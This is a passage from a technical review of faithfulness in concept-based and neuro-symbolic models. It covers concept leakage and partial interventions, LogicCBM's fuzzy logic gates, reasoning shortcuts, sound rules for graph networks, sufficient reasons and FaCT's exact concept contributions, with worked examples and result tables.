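| Species identified correctly | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Concept accuracy (area under the ROC curve) | 93.7% | 93.9% |
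| Five largest weights per species in common with an independent model | 4.31 | 4.45 |

The last row shows that, on average, the two models shared 4.31 of the five inputs with the largest weights for a species, nearly as many as two independent models that differed only in their random starting values. Without the training term, the figure for the hybrid was 2.01. The hybrid also improved more when people corrected its concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that a leaky model can be as interpretable by the usual measures as one without leakage, and that critics should state which measure they mean.

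These results show that leakage does not always ruin interventions. They also make the choice between the two models look easy for a user who wants accurate predictions and a way to correct them.

### Correcting some concepts but not others

The training term covers the case in which someone corrects every concept. With dozens or hundreds of concepts, a user will probably correct only a few. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, a paper from October that Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, examine what happens then. They call an intervention harmful if it raises the average loss. For a set $S$ of corrected concepts, the harm is

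$$\eta(S) = \mathcal{R}_S - \mathcal{R}_\varnothing$$

where $\mathcal{R}_S$ is the average loss after the corrections and $\mathcal{R}_\varnothing$ the average loss before them.

Correcting a concept value can make a model's answer wrong even without leakage. Suppose the rule for some species is "crest ∧ red belly", and a bird of another species has a crest and a pale belly. The encoder misses the crest and classifies the belly as red, so the model correctly outputs no. If a person corrects only the crest, the output changes to yes. If they also correct the belly, it returns to no. Leakage can cause the same problem, because training may have made the unnamed activations compensate for the encoder's usual mistakes, and that compensation remains after a person fixes a mistake.

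Verghese and colleagues prove that correcting concepts can do harm even when leakage is benign. For any level of harm, there is a case in which localisation holds exactly, sufficiency holds as closely as one likes, and the harm from correcting the concepts exceeds that level. Espinosa Zarlenga had already acknowledged that these two conditions alone can't guarantee useful interventions, which also depend on the label predictor, so the result is less of a reversal than it seems.

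Their experiment with the training term is more damaging to the defence. They drew up 80 different lists of 50 bird concepts, trained three hybrid models on each, and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. One model had no special training for interventions, one used $L_{int}$, and one also used a new term:

$$L_{mono} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ \ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S)\big]$$

Here $\ell_S$ is the loss on one example after correcting the concepts in $S$. The term penalises the model whenever correcting one more concept, $i$, increases the loss.

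| | No special training | $L_{int}$ | $L_{int}$ and $L_{mono}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders that pass through a harmful state | – | 91.2% | 51.4% |
| Greatest harm along the way (mean) | – | 0.0054 | 0.0004 |
| Species identified correctly | 77.9% | 78.2% | 78.1% |
| Mean squared error of the concept scores | 0.141 | 0.156 | 0.146 |

With $L_{int}$ alone, correcting all 50 concepts helped on average, but most orders of correction made the model worse at some step than it was with no correction. The 91.2% figure can make the harm seem larger than it was, because it includes every order in which the average loss rose above its starting value at any step, however slightly. The average peak of 0.0054 is about a quarter of the harm that full correction did in the model without special training (0.0198). Still, a user who stops after a few corrections can't tell whether they have helped. Harm was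 also greater for concept lists that left out more of the relevant information, which is the situation that leakage was supposed to make manageable. The training term also made the concept scores less accurate, which the June paper didn't find.

### Useful corrections, incomplete explanations

A model that responds well to every correction may still base much of its answer on something else, because a correction shows only that the corrected concept affects the prediction. Suppose the hybrid model adds up evidence for a species from the crest, the red belly and an unnamed activation that responds to the shape of the tail. Correcting the crest score moves the total in the right direction every time, but the tail may still decide the answer in many photographs.

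Comparing the five largest weights doesn't settle this either, because it leaves out the rest. If each of the 22 concepts had a weight of 1 and each of the 500 unnamed activations had a weight of 0.05, the top five would all be concepts, even though the unnamed weights would add up to 25 and the concept weights to only 22. Weights are also hard to compare unless the inputs vary over similar ranges.

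Judging by the accuracy figures, the unnamed activations seem to matter a great deal. The hybrid is right on 73.3% of the photographs and the independent model on 47.6%. If an explanation based on the 22 concepts is about as accurate as the independent model, it will give a different answer from the hybrid it is supposed to explain on at least a quarter of the photographs.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either if the list of concepts is incomplete. This confuses explaining why a bird belongs to its species, which an incomplete list can't fully do, with explaining the model's answer. If the predictor receives only the concept scores, those scores determine the model's answer, right or wrong, and a reader can follow the calculation from the scores to the answer. In the hybrid model, a reader also needs the 500 unnamed activations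 to follow it.

He also points out that partial explanations are useful and that experts often give them. That is fair if the reader knows how partial the explanation is. Yeh and colleagues' completeness score is one way to measure this. A more direct test for a hybrid model would be to replace the unnamed activations with those from another bird chosen at random and count how often the model's answer changes.

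## Can faithfulness be built in or proved?

Tests can show that an explanation is unfaithful, but they can't prove that one is faithful, because a different explanation may fit just as well. Some researchers therefore try to guarantee faithfulness by building networks that compute their answers with logic, or by proving that rules hold for a trained network on every possible input. Others split each class score exactly into contributions from concepts instead of using logic.

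### Making the formula the calculation

LogicCBM, the model in which Vemuri and colleagues found an XOR for the Grasshopper Sparrow, has a layer of logic gates between the concept encoder and the final weights. Gates that accept only 0 and 1 would be hard to train, like GLGExplainer's hard assignment, so LogicCBM uses fuzzy gates, which accept any scores $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 1:

$$a \wedge b = ab \qquad a \vee b = a + b - ab \qquad a \oplus b = a + b - 2ab \qquad (a \Rightarrow b) = 1 - a + ab$$

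The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR. If both scores are 0 or 1, these formulas give the same answers as the usual truth tables.

Two inputs allow $2^4 = 16$ truth tables, with one logic gate for each, and each neuron in the layer can become any of these gates. A neuron receives one pair of concepts and gives each gate a share, which training adjusts. The shares add up to 1. The neuron computes all 16 gates, multiplies each result by its gate's share and outputs the largest product. The score for each species is a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs (250 neurons for the birds).

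Suppose a neuron receives "red belly" and "spotted wings", and training has left XOR with a share of 0.7 and AND with 0.3:

| Bird | Red belly | Spotted wings | 0.7 × XOR | 0.3 × AND | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male lake thrush | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.57 |
| Bird with both marks | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

This neuron's output for the second bird comes from AND, even though a reader would call it an XOR neuron. Such a label is exact only if one gate has nearly the whole share. Likewise, the published formula for a species lists only the gates with the largest weights. Anyone can reproduce the model's answer from the concept scores, but only by using all 250 gates.

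Vemuri and colleagues report that LogicCBM made no errors on artificial pictures whose classes followed known formulas, and that it recovered the three rules they list. The Deep Concept Reasoner, published by Barbiero, Ciravegna and others in 2023, misclassified 0.4% to 1.7% of the same pictures. It uses small neural networks to choose, for each input, which concepts a rule should contain and which to negate, and then evaluates the rule. The evaluation is easy to follow, but the rule doesn't show why the networks chose it for that input.

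Vemuri and colleagues compare LogicCBM's 81.1% on the CUB birds only with other concept models. Koh and colleagues' ordinary network got 82.5% with the same kind of image encoder, so the cost of the gates seems small, though the two set-ups differ. The more expressive gates do matter. Without XOR, implication and six others, accuracy fell to 63.3%, which is oddly lower than the 75.2% of a plain weighted sum. Two layers of gates would allow longer formulas, but accuracy fell to 77.6% with two layers and 58.8% with three. (The deeper versions also had fewer gates per layer.)

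The inputs to the gates are also in doubt. When Vemuri and colleagues trained the logic layer on the true concept labels instead of the encoder's scores, it identified only 64% of the birds. The scores therefore contain more information about the species than the labels do. The extra information may be leakage, or the encoder may be smoothing out mistakes in the labels. The model was also more accurate when it had more freedom to depart from the labels. Its accuracy dropped from 81.6% to 47.2% when they gave concept errors ten times as much weight in training.

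Niu, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a similar bottleneck for graph neural networks in *Revealing Combinatorial Reasoning of GNNs via Graph Concept Bottleneck Layer*. Their concepts are computation trees, like those of *GraphTrail*, and they keep the trees most informative about the class. The network learns to predict a score for each tree, and a weighted sum of the scores, which they call a "soft logical rule", gives the answer. The sum shows how much each concept counts, but like any weighted sum of separate concepts, it can't express an XOR.

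The bottleneck didn't reduce accuracy. The better of two versions beat GIN, the ordinary graph network it is based on, on all ten datasets, by 0.6 to 11.1 percentage points. In one set of molecules, two of the concepts with large weights were ring structures that biochemists already associate with the drug target. But on the four datasets where Niu and colleagues tried randomly chosen trees, accuracy fell by only 0.1 to 1.1 points, so high accuracy is not evidence that the chosen concepts are the important ones.

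They also argue that the concepts work together, because changing the weights of two ring concepts at once corrected 15 molecules, which they say is more than the two separate changes combined. But their table shows that the separate changes corrected 11 and 8 molecules, a total of 19.

### The right formula with the wrong concepts

Even if a formula is exactly what the network computes, its symbols may not mean what people take them to mean. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) explains this problem for models in which people supply the formula and the network learns the concepts, usually without concept labels. Such a model takes a reasoning shortcut if it gives the right answers and satisfies the formula but has learned the wrong concepts.

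Their main example is a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The training photographs are labelled only "stop" or "go". Let $c$ be the true values of the two concepts in a photograph, $m(c)$ the values the encoder reports, and $f$ the formula. The encoder fits the data perfectly if

$$f(m(c)) = f(c)$$

for every $c$ that occurs in training. If neither a pedestrian nor a red light is present, the encoder must report neither. In each of the other three situations it may report a pedestrian, a red light or both, since all three lead to "stop". That makes $3^3 = 27$ possible readings of the symbols, and only one of them is the intended one.

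In one of the wrong readings, the "red light" symbol is true for both red lights and pedestrians, and the "pedestrian" symbol is never true. The car always stops correctly, but when someone is crossing the road, its explanation is "red light". If engineers reused these concepts in an ambulance, which may ignore red lights in an emergency if no pedestrians are present, the ambulance would treat a pedestrian as a red light and drive into them during an emergency.

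According to Marconato and colleagues, whether the meanings are uniquely determined depends on the formula, the situations the training data cover, the training loss, and the kinds of function the encoder can learn. The table shows how each of these factors, and labelling the concepts, changes the number of readings in the example.

| Training condition | Readings that fit |
|---|---|
| The stop rule, with all four situations in the data | 27 |
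| No photograph shows a pedestrian and a red light together | 36 |
| The loss also requires that the four situations can be told apart from the reported concepts | 6 |
| The data include emergencies, in which the car stops only for pedestrians | 4 |
| Each score can depend only on its own kind of object | 1 |
| Every photograph has concept labels | 1 |

The six readings in the third row still include the one that swaps pedestrians and red lights. The emergencies fix the meaning of "pedestrian", but "red light" can still be wrong whenever a pedestrian is present. The fifth condition works, but guaranteeing it would require solving most of the problem first. Labels are the surest remedy but the most expensive, and Marconato and colleagues consider it an open problem to find an effective remedy that needs little labelling.

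*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the constraints. The stop rule, for example, stays the same if you swap "pedestrian" and "red light". The paper proves that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete and that finding the smallest repair is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) adds a cruder kind of shortcut, in which a model satisfies a constraint trivially. When the only constraint is "if there is a pedestrian, stop", a network can satisfy it by never reporting a pedestrian.

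LogicCBM has even more freedom because it learns its gates as well as its concepts. If "red belly" came to mean a pale belly, the neuron could switch from XOR to its negation and give the same answers. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) extend the theory to such models in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*. They derive conditions under which both the concepts and the formula can be identified, and find that existing methods often fail to meet them, even when several remedies are combined. LogicCBM's concept labels rule out a complete reversal like the "red belly" one, but they don't keep other information out of the scores.

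### Proving rules about a trained network

A knowledge graph stores facts as labelled nodes and edges, such as "Ana is a lecturer" and "Ana advises Ben". Its symbols come from the data, so there is no concept encoder that could change their meaning. Graph neural networks predict facts missing from the graph. *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* (Morris and Horrocks, 2025) proves rules about these predictions.

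A rule is sound for a network if, on every possible graph, the network predicts every fact that the rule implies. This is much stronger than fidelity, which covers only observed cases. But soundness works in only one direction, because the network may also predict facts that no rule implies. A rule that holds in both directions may not exist, because some of these networks label a node exactly when at least half of its neighbours have a certain property, and no first-order formula can express "at least half".

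Morris and Horrocks prove that only very simple rules of the kind "if these facts hold, so does this one" can be sound for networks that average over neighbours and have no negative weights. Suppose the rule "anyone who advises a graduate student is a professor" is sound for such a network. The rule must then hold for a person who advises one graduate student and 999 other people about whom the graph contains nothing else, although the student hardly affects the average. As the number of other people grows, the average approaches that of someone who advises only such people. The network must therefore classify anyone who advises anybody as a professor, so the condition about graduate students is superfluous.

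Checking one of these simple rules takes a single run of the network. To check "anyone who advises somebody is a professor", one runs the network on a graph containing only two people and the fact that one advises the other. If it predicts that the adviser is a professor, the rule holds for every graph, because a network without negative weights can't give an adviser a lower score in any other graph.

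The table shows averages over five training runs. LUBM describes universities, FB237v1 and NELLv1 contain general facts, and WN18RRv1 contains relations between word meanings. Researchers built the last two datasets from known rules.

| Dataset | Accuracy, any weights | Accuracy, no negative weights | Sound rules with conditions | Sound rules without conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUBM | 97.1% | 91.5% | 11.6 | 2 |
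| FB237v1 | 68.7% | 71.8% | 136 | 29 |
| NELLv1 | 75.2% | 93.4% | 1 | 0 |
| WN18RRv1 | 93.7% | 95.5% | 0 | 0 |
| WN-sym (simple rules) | 99.4% | 100% | 0.4 | 0 |
| WN-hier_nmhier (some rules have exceptions) | 86.2% | 71.6% | 53.6 | 0 |

Banning negative weights raised accuracy on four of these datasets. It lowered accuracy most where the rules have exceptions, since a network without negative weights can't treat a fact as evidence against a conclusion. On WN-sym, the network was always right on the test data but yielded almost no sound rules, even though simple rules had generated the dataset.

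The strangest results are in the last column. A rule without conditions applies to everything, and one such rule for LUBM is "everything is a publication". Morris and Horrocks explain that publications in LUBM have no incoming edges. The ban on negative weights probably contributes to this rule, because a network that can't use an incoming edge as evidence against "publication" can label nodes without incoming edges as publications only if it labels every other node that way too.

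When no simple rule covers a prediction, Morris and Horrocks construct a longer one that is always sound. It describes everything around the node that the network can see, and limits the number of neighbours so that extra ones cannot dilute the average. On LUBM, these longer rules had 25 conditions on average, and trying the simple rules first reduced the average to 11. The simple rules, which have at most four conditions each, covered all but 22 of 1,990 correct predictions. If the average of 11 is for the same predictions, the rules for the remaining 22 must average about 600 conditions.

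### Reasons that suffice

Another kind of proof concerns a single prediction. A minimal sufficient reason, also called an abductive explanation, is a set of input values that guarantees the prediction whatever the other inputs are, and that has no smaller subset that does the same. Under the rule "crest ∧ red belly" for "lake thrush", if a bird has a crest, a red belly and spotted wings, the crest and the belly together are a minimal sufficient reason for "lake thrush". A bird with no crest and a pale belly has two minimal sufficient reasons for "not a lake thrush", because either feature alone is enough to rule it out.

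Cavalcante and Rocha compute such reasons for a linear graph network that sorts scientific papers by topic. It adds up contributions from the words in a paper and in papers up to two citation steps away. Let $\delta_i$ be the amount by which word $i$ favours the predicted topic over a rival. If the words in a set $S$ stay and any of the others may disappear, the lowest possible lead over the rival is

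$$\sum_{i \in S} \delta_i + \sum_{i \notin S} \min(0, \delta_i)$$

The set suffices if this number is at least 0 for every rival. Suppose there is one rival and four words contribute 3, 2, 0.5 and −1. The method checks in order whether each word can be dropped. Without the first word, the lowest lead is 2 + 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, so the first word is dropped. Dropping the second as well would lower it to −0.5, so the second is kept. The third can be dropped, since 2 − 1 = 1, and so can the fourth. This leaves the second word alone as the reason. The explanation is correct, but it omits the word with the largest contribution, and a different order would have produced a different reason.

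The guarantee covers only the removal of words. Adding words to a paper can change the topic even though the sufficient reason is still there.

These reasons can also be very long, counting a word once for each paper it appears in. The median was 32 words for one collection of papers, 35 for another and 292 for PubMed, where the longest had 45,288. Cavalcante and Rocha therefore train a decision tree on these reasons to obtain global rules, with conditions such as "this word, one citation away, is part of the reason". For PubMed, 31 rules, with about four conditions each, matched the network on 99.9% of the test papers. For the other two collections, agreement was 90.7% with 77 rules and 83.5% with 72.

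The guarantee is lost in this last step, as Cavalcante and Rocha acknowledge, so the global rules are an ordinary surrogate. The fidelity figures also make the rules look better than they are, because the conditions can reveal the classification that the rules are meant to predict. Checking whether a word is part of the reason for a paper's classification requires already knowing how the network classified the paper.

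### What a correct but useless rule explains

The rule "Everything is a publication" accurately describes the network, even though it is absurd as a claim about universities. Engineers can see from it that the model has a serious defect, which 91.5% accuracy would not have revealed. The rule also explains why the network labels any particular item a publication, since the item's properties make no difference. An accurate but absurd rule is therefore more useful for finding faults than a sensible approximation that hides them.

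A computer can check a rule with hundreds of conditions, so the rule works as a certificate, but it nearly repeats the input and is far too long for most readers. A proof of the rule doesn't show which conditions matter most or what the network would do in a similar case that the rule doesn't cover.

Neither kind of proof describes the mechanism, because networks that calculate differently can have the same sound rules and the same sufficient reasons.

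### Exact contributions without logic

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) presents an image classifier that breaks each class score into contributions from individual concepts instead of producing formulas. The contributions add up exactly to the score.

FaCT uses B-cos layers, an existing design that makes such accounting possible. An ordinary neuron adds a constant, the bias, to its weighted sum, and no input can take the credit for it. A B-cos neuron has no bias. In the simplest version, it multiplies the weighted sum by the size of the cosine between its weights $w$ (which have length 1) and the input $x$:

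$$\text{output} = (w \cdot x)\,|\cos(w, x)|$$

Suppose the weights are (0.8, 0.6) and the input is (4, −3). The weighted sum is 3.2 − 1.8 = 1.4 and the cosine is 0.28, so the output is their product, about 0.39. For this input, the neuron computes a weighted sum with weights 0.28 × (0.8, 0.6). The two inputs contribute about 0.90 and −0.50, which add up to the output. For any given picture, a stack of such layers also reduces to one weighted sum, with weights that depend on the picture.

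Parchami-Araghi and colleagues get concepts by inserting a sparse autoencoder between two layers. It has 8,192 or 16,384 candidate concepts and usually allows at most 16 or 32 to be active at each position in the picture. It has no biases either. The later layers receive only the activations the autoencoder rebuilds from the concepts, so all the information passes through the concepts, and each concept's activation can be traced back to pixels in the same way. For example, when the model mistook a picture of basketball for volleyball, concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs had contributed to the scores for both sports.

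The sums are exact, but a concept's contribution isn't the amount the output would change if the concept were removed. In the example, the second input contributes −0.50, but removing it raises the output by about 2.17, because the weight applied to the first input also changes. The input becomes (4, 0), the weighted sum is 3.2 and the cosine is 0.8, so the output is 2.56.

Contributions can still be a good guide to what matters. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues deleted concepts in order of contribution, the class score and accuracy fell faster than when they used rankings from two older methods. In the earlier layers, a few concepts were active in every picture, and deleting those alone ruined accuracy. These concepts probably represent an average picture, so they appear in every explanation but give no information about the particular case. Ranking by contribution still worked best when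 these concepts were left in place.

To measure whether a concept responds to the same thing in different pictures, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues use a second vision network, DINOv2. For concept $k$ and picture $I$, they average DINOv2's features over the pixels that activated the concept, which gives a list of numbers $E_k(I)$. The consistency is

$$\sum_{I \neq J} S_{k,I}\, S_{k,J} \cos\big(E_k(I), E_k(J)\big)$$

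where $S_{k,I}$ is picture $I$'s share of the concept's total activation. The C²-score is the average over all concepts minus the consistency of a random concept. In one layer, it rose from 0.11 for single channels of the original network to 0.39 for FaCT's concepts. The score depends on what DINOv2 treats as similar, but for all 38 participants in a user study it correlated positively with their own ratings.

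Those participants rated how interpretable each concept's set of pictures was on a five-point scale. FaCT's concepts scored far higher than single channels. Highlighting the relevant pixels raised the scores of early-layer concepts by about half a point. But that comparison covered concepts that had scored 2.5 or less without highlights, and scores selected for being low tend to rise on a second rating anyway. The study measures plausibility, because participants didn't have to predict the model's answers or find the concept in a new picture. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues say that faithful contributions don't guarantee interpretable concepts.

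On ImageNet, FaCT's accuracy was less than 3 percentage points below that of the same B-cos network without the autoencoder.

### How the approaches compare

| | Logic built in | Rules proved afterwards | Exact contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | LogicCBM, graph concept bottleneck | Sound rules, minimal sufficient reasons | FaCT |
| What is exact | The step from concept scores to the answer | A statement about every input that meets the conditions | The sum of the contributions, for one picture at a time |
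| What remains open | What the scores mean | Cases without a rule, and how the network computes its answer | What the concepts mean, and what happens if one changes |
| Readability | Two concepts per gate, but 250 weighted gates for the birds | From no conditions to many thousands | Example pictures with highlighted pixels, no names |
| Accuracy | 81.1% on birds (ordinary network: 82.5%); on graphs, above the ordinary network | From 15 points below to 18 above the same network with unrestricted weights | Less than 3 points below the same network without concepts |
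| Largest model shown | Inception V3, an image network | Two-layer graph networks | ResNet-50, an image network |

The accuracy figures for proved rules apply to the sound rules only, since minimal sufficient reasons leave the network unchanged.

For photographs, FaCT claims the least and comes closest to achieving what it claims. It doesn't offer a rule, and its sums hold whether or not anyone can name the concepts. LogicCBM claims more, but trusting its formulas also requires trusting the encoder. Proofs are the best choice where the inputs are already symbols, as in a knowledge graph, and where finding faults matters more than a short explanation.

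All of these models are small. Inception V3 and ResNet-50 have roughly 25 million parameters each, while the language models in Wang and colleagues' study of written reasoning had up to 9 billion. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested FaCT only on images. They expect it to extend to language because other researchers have already used B-cos layers and sparse autoencoders, separately, in language models.
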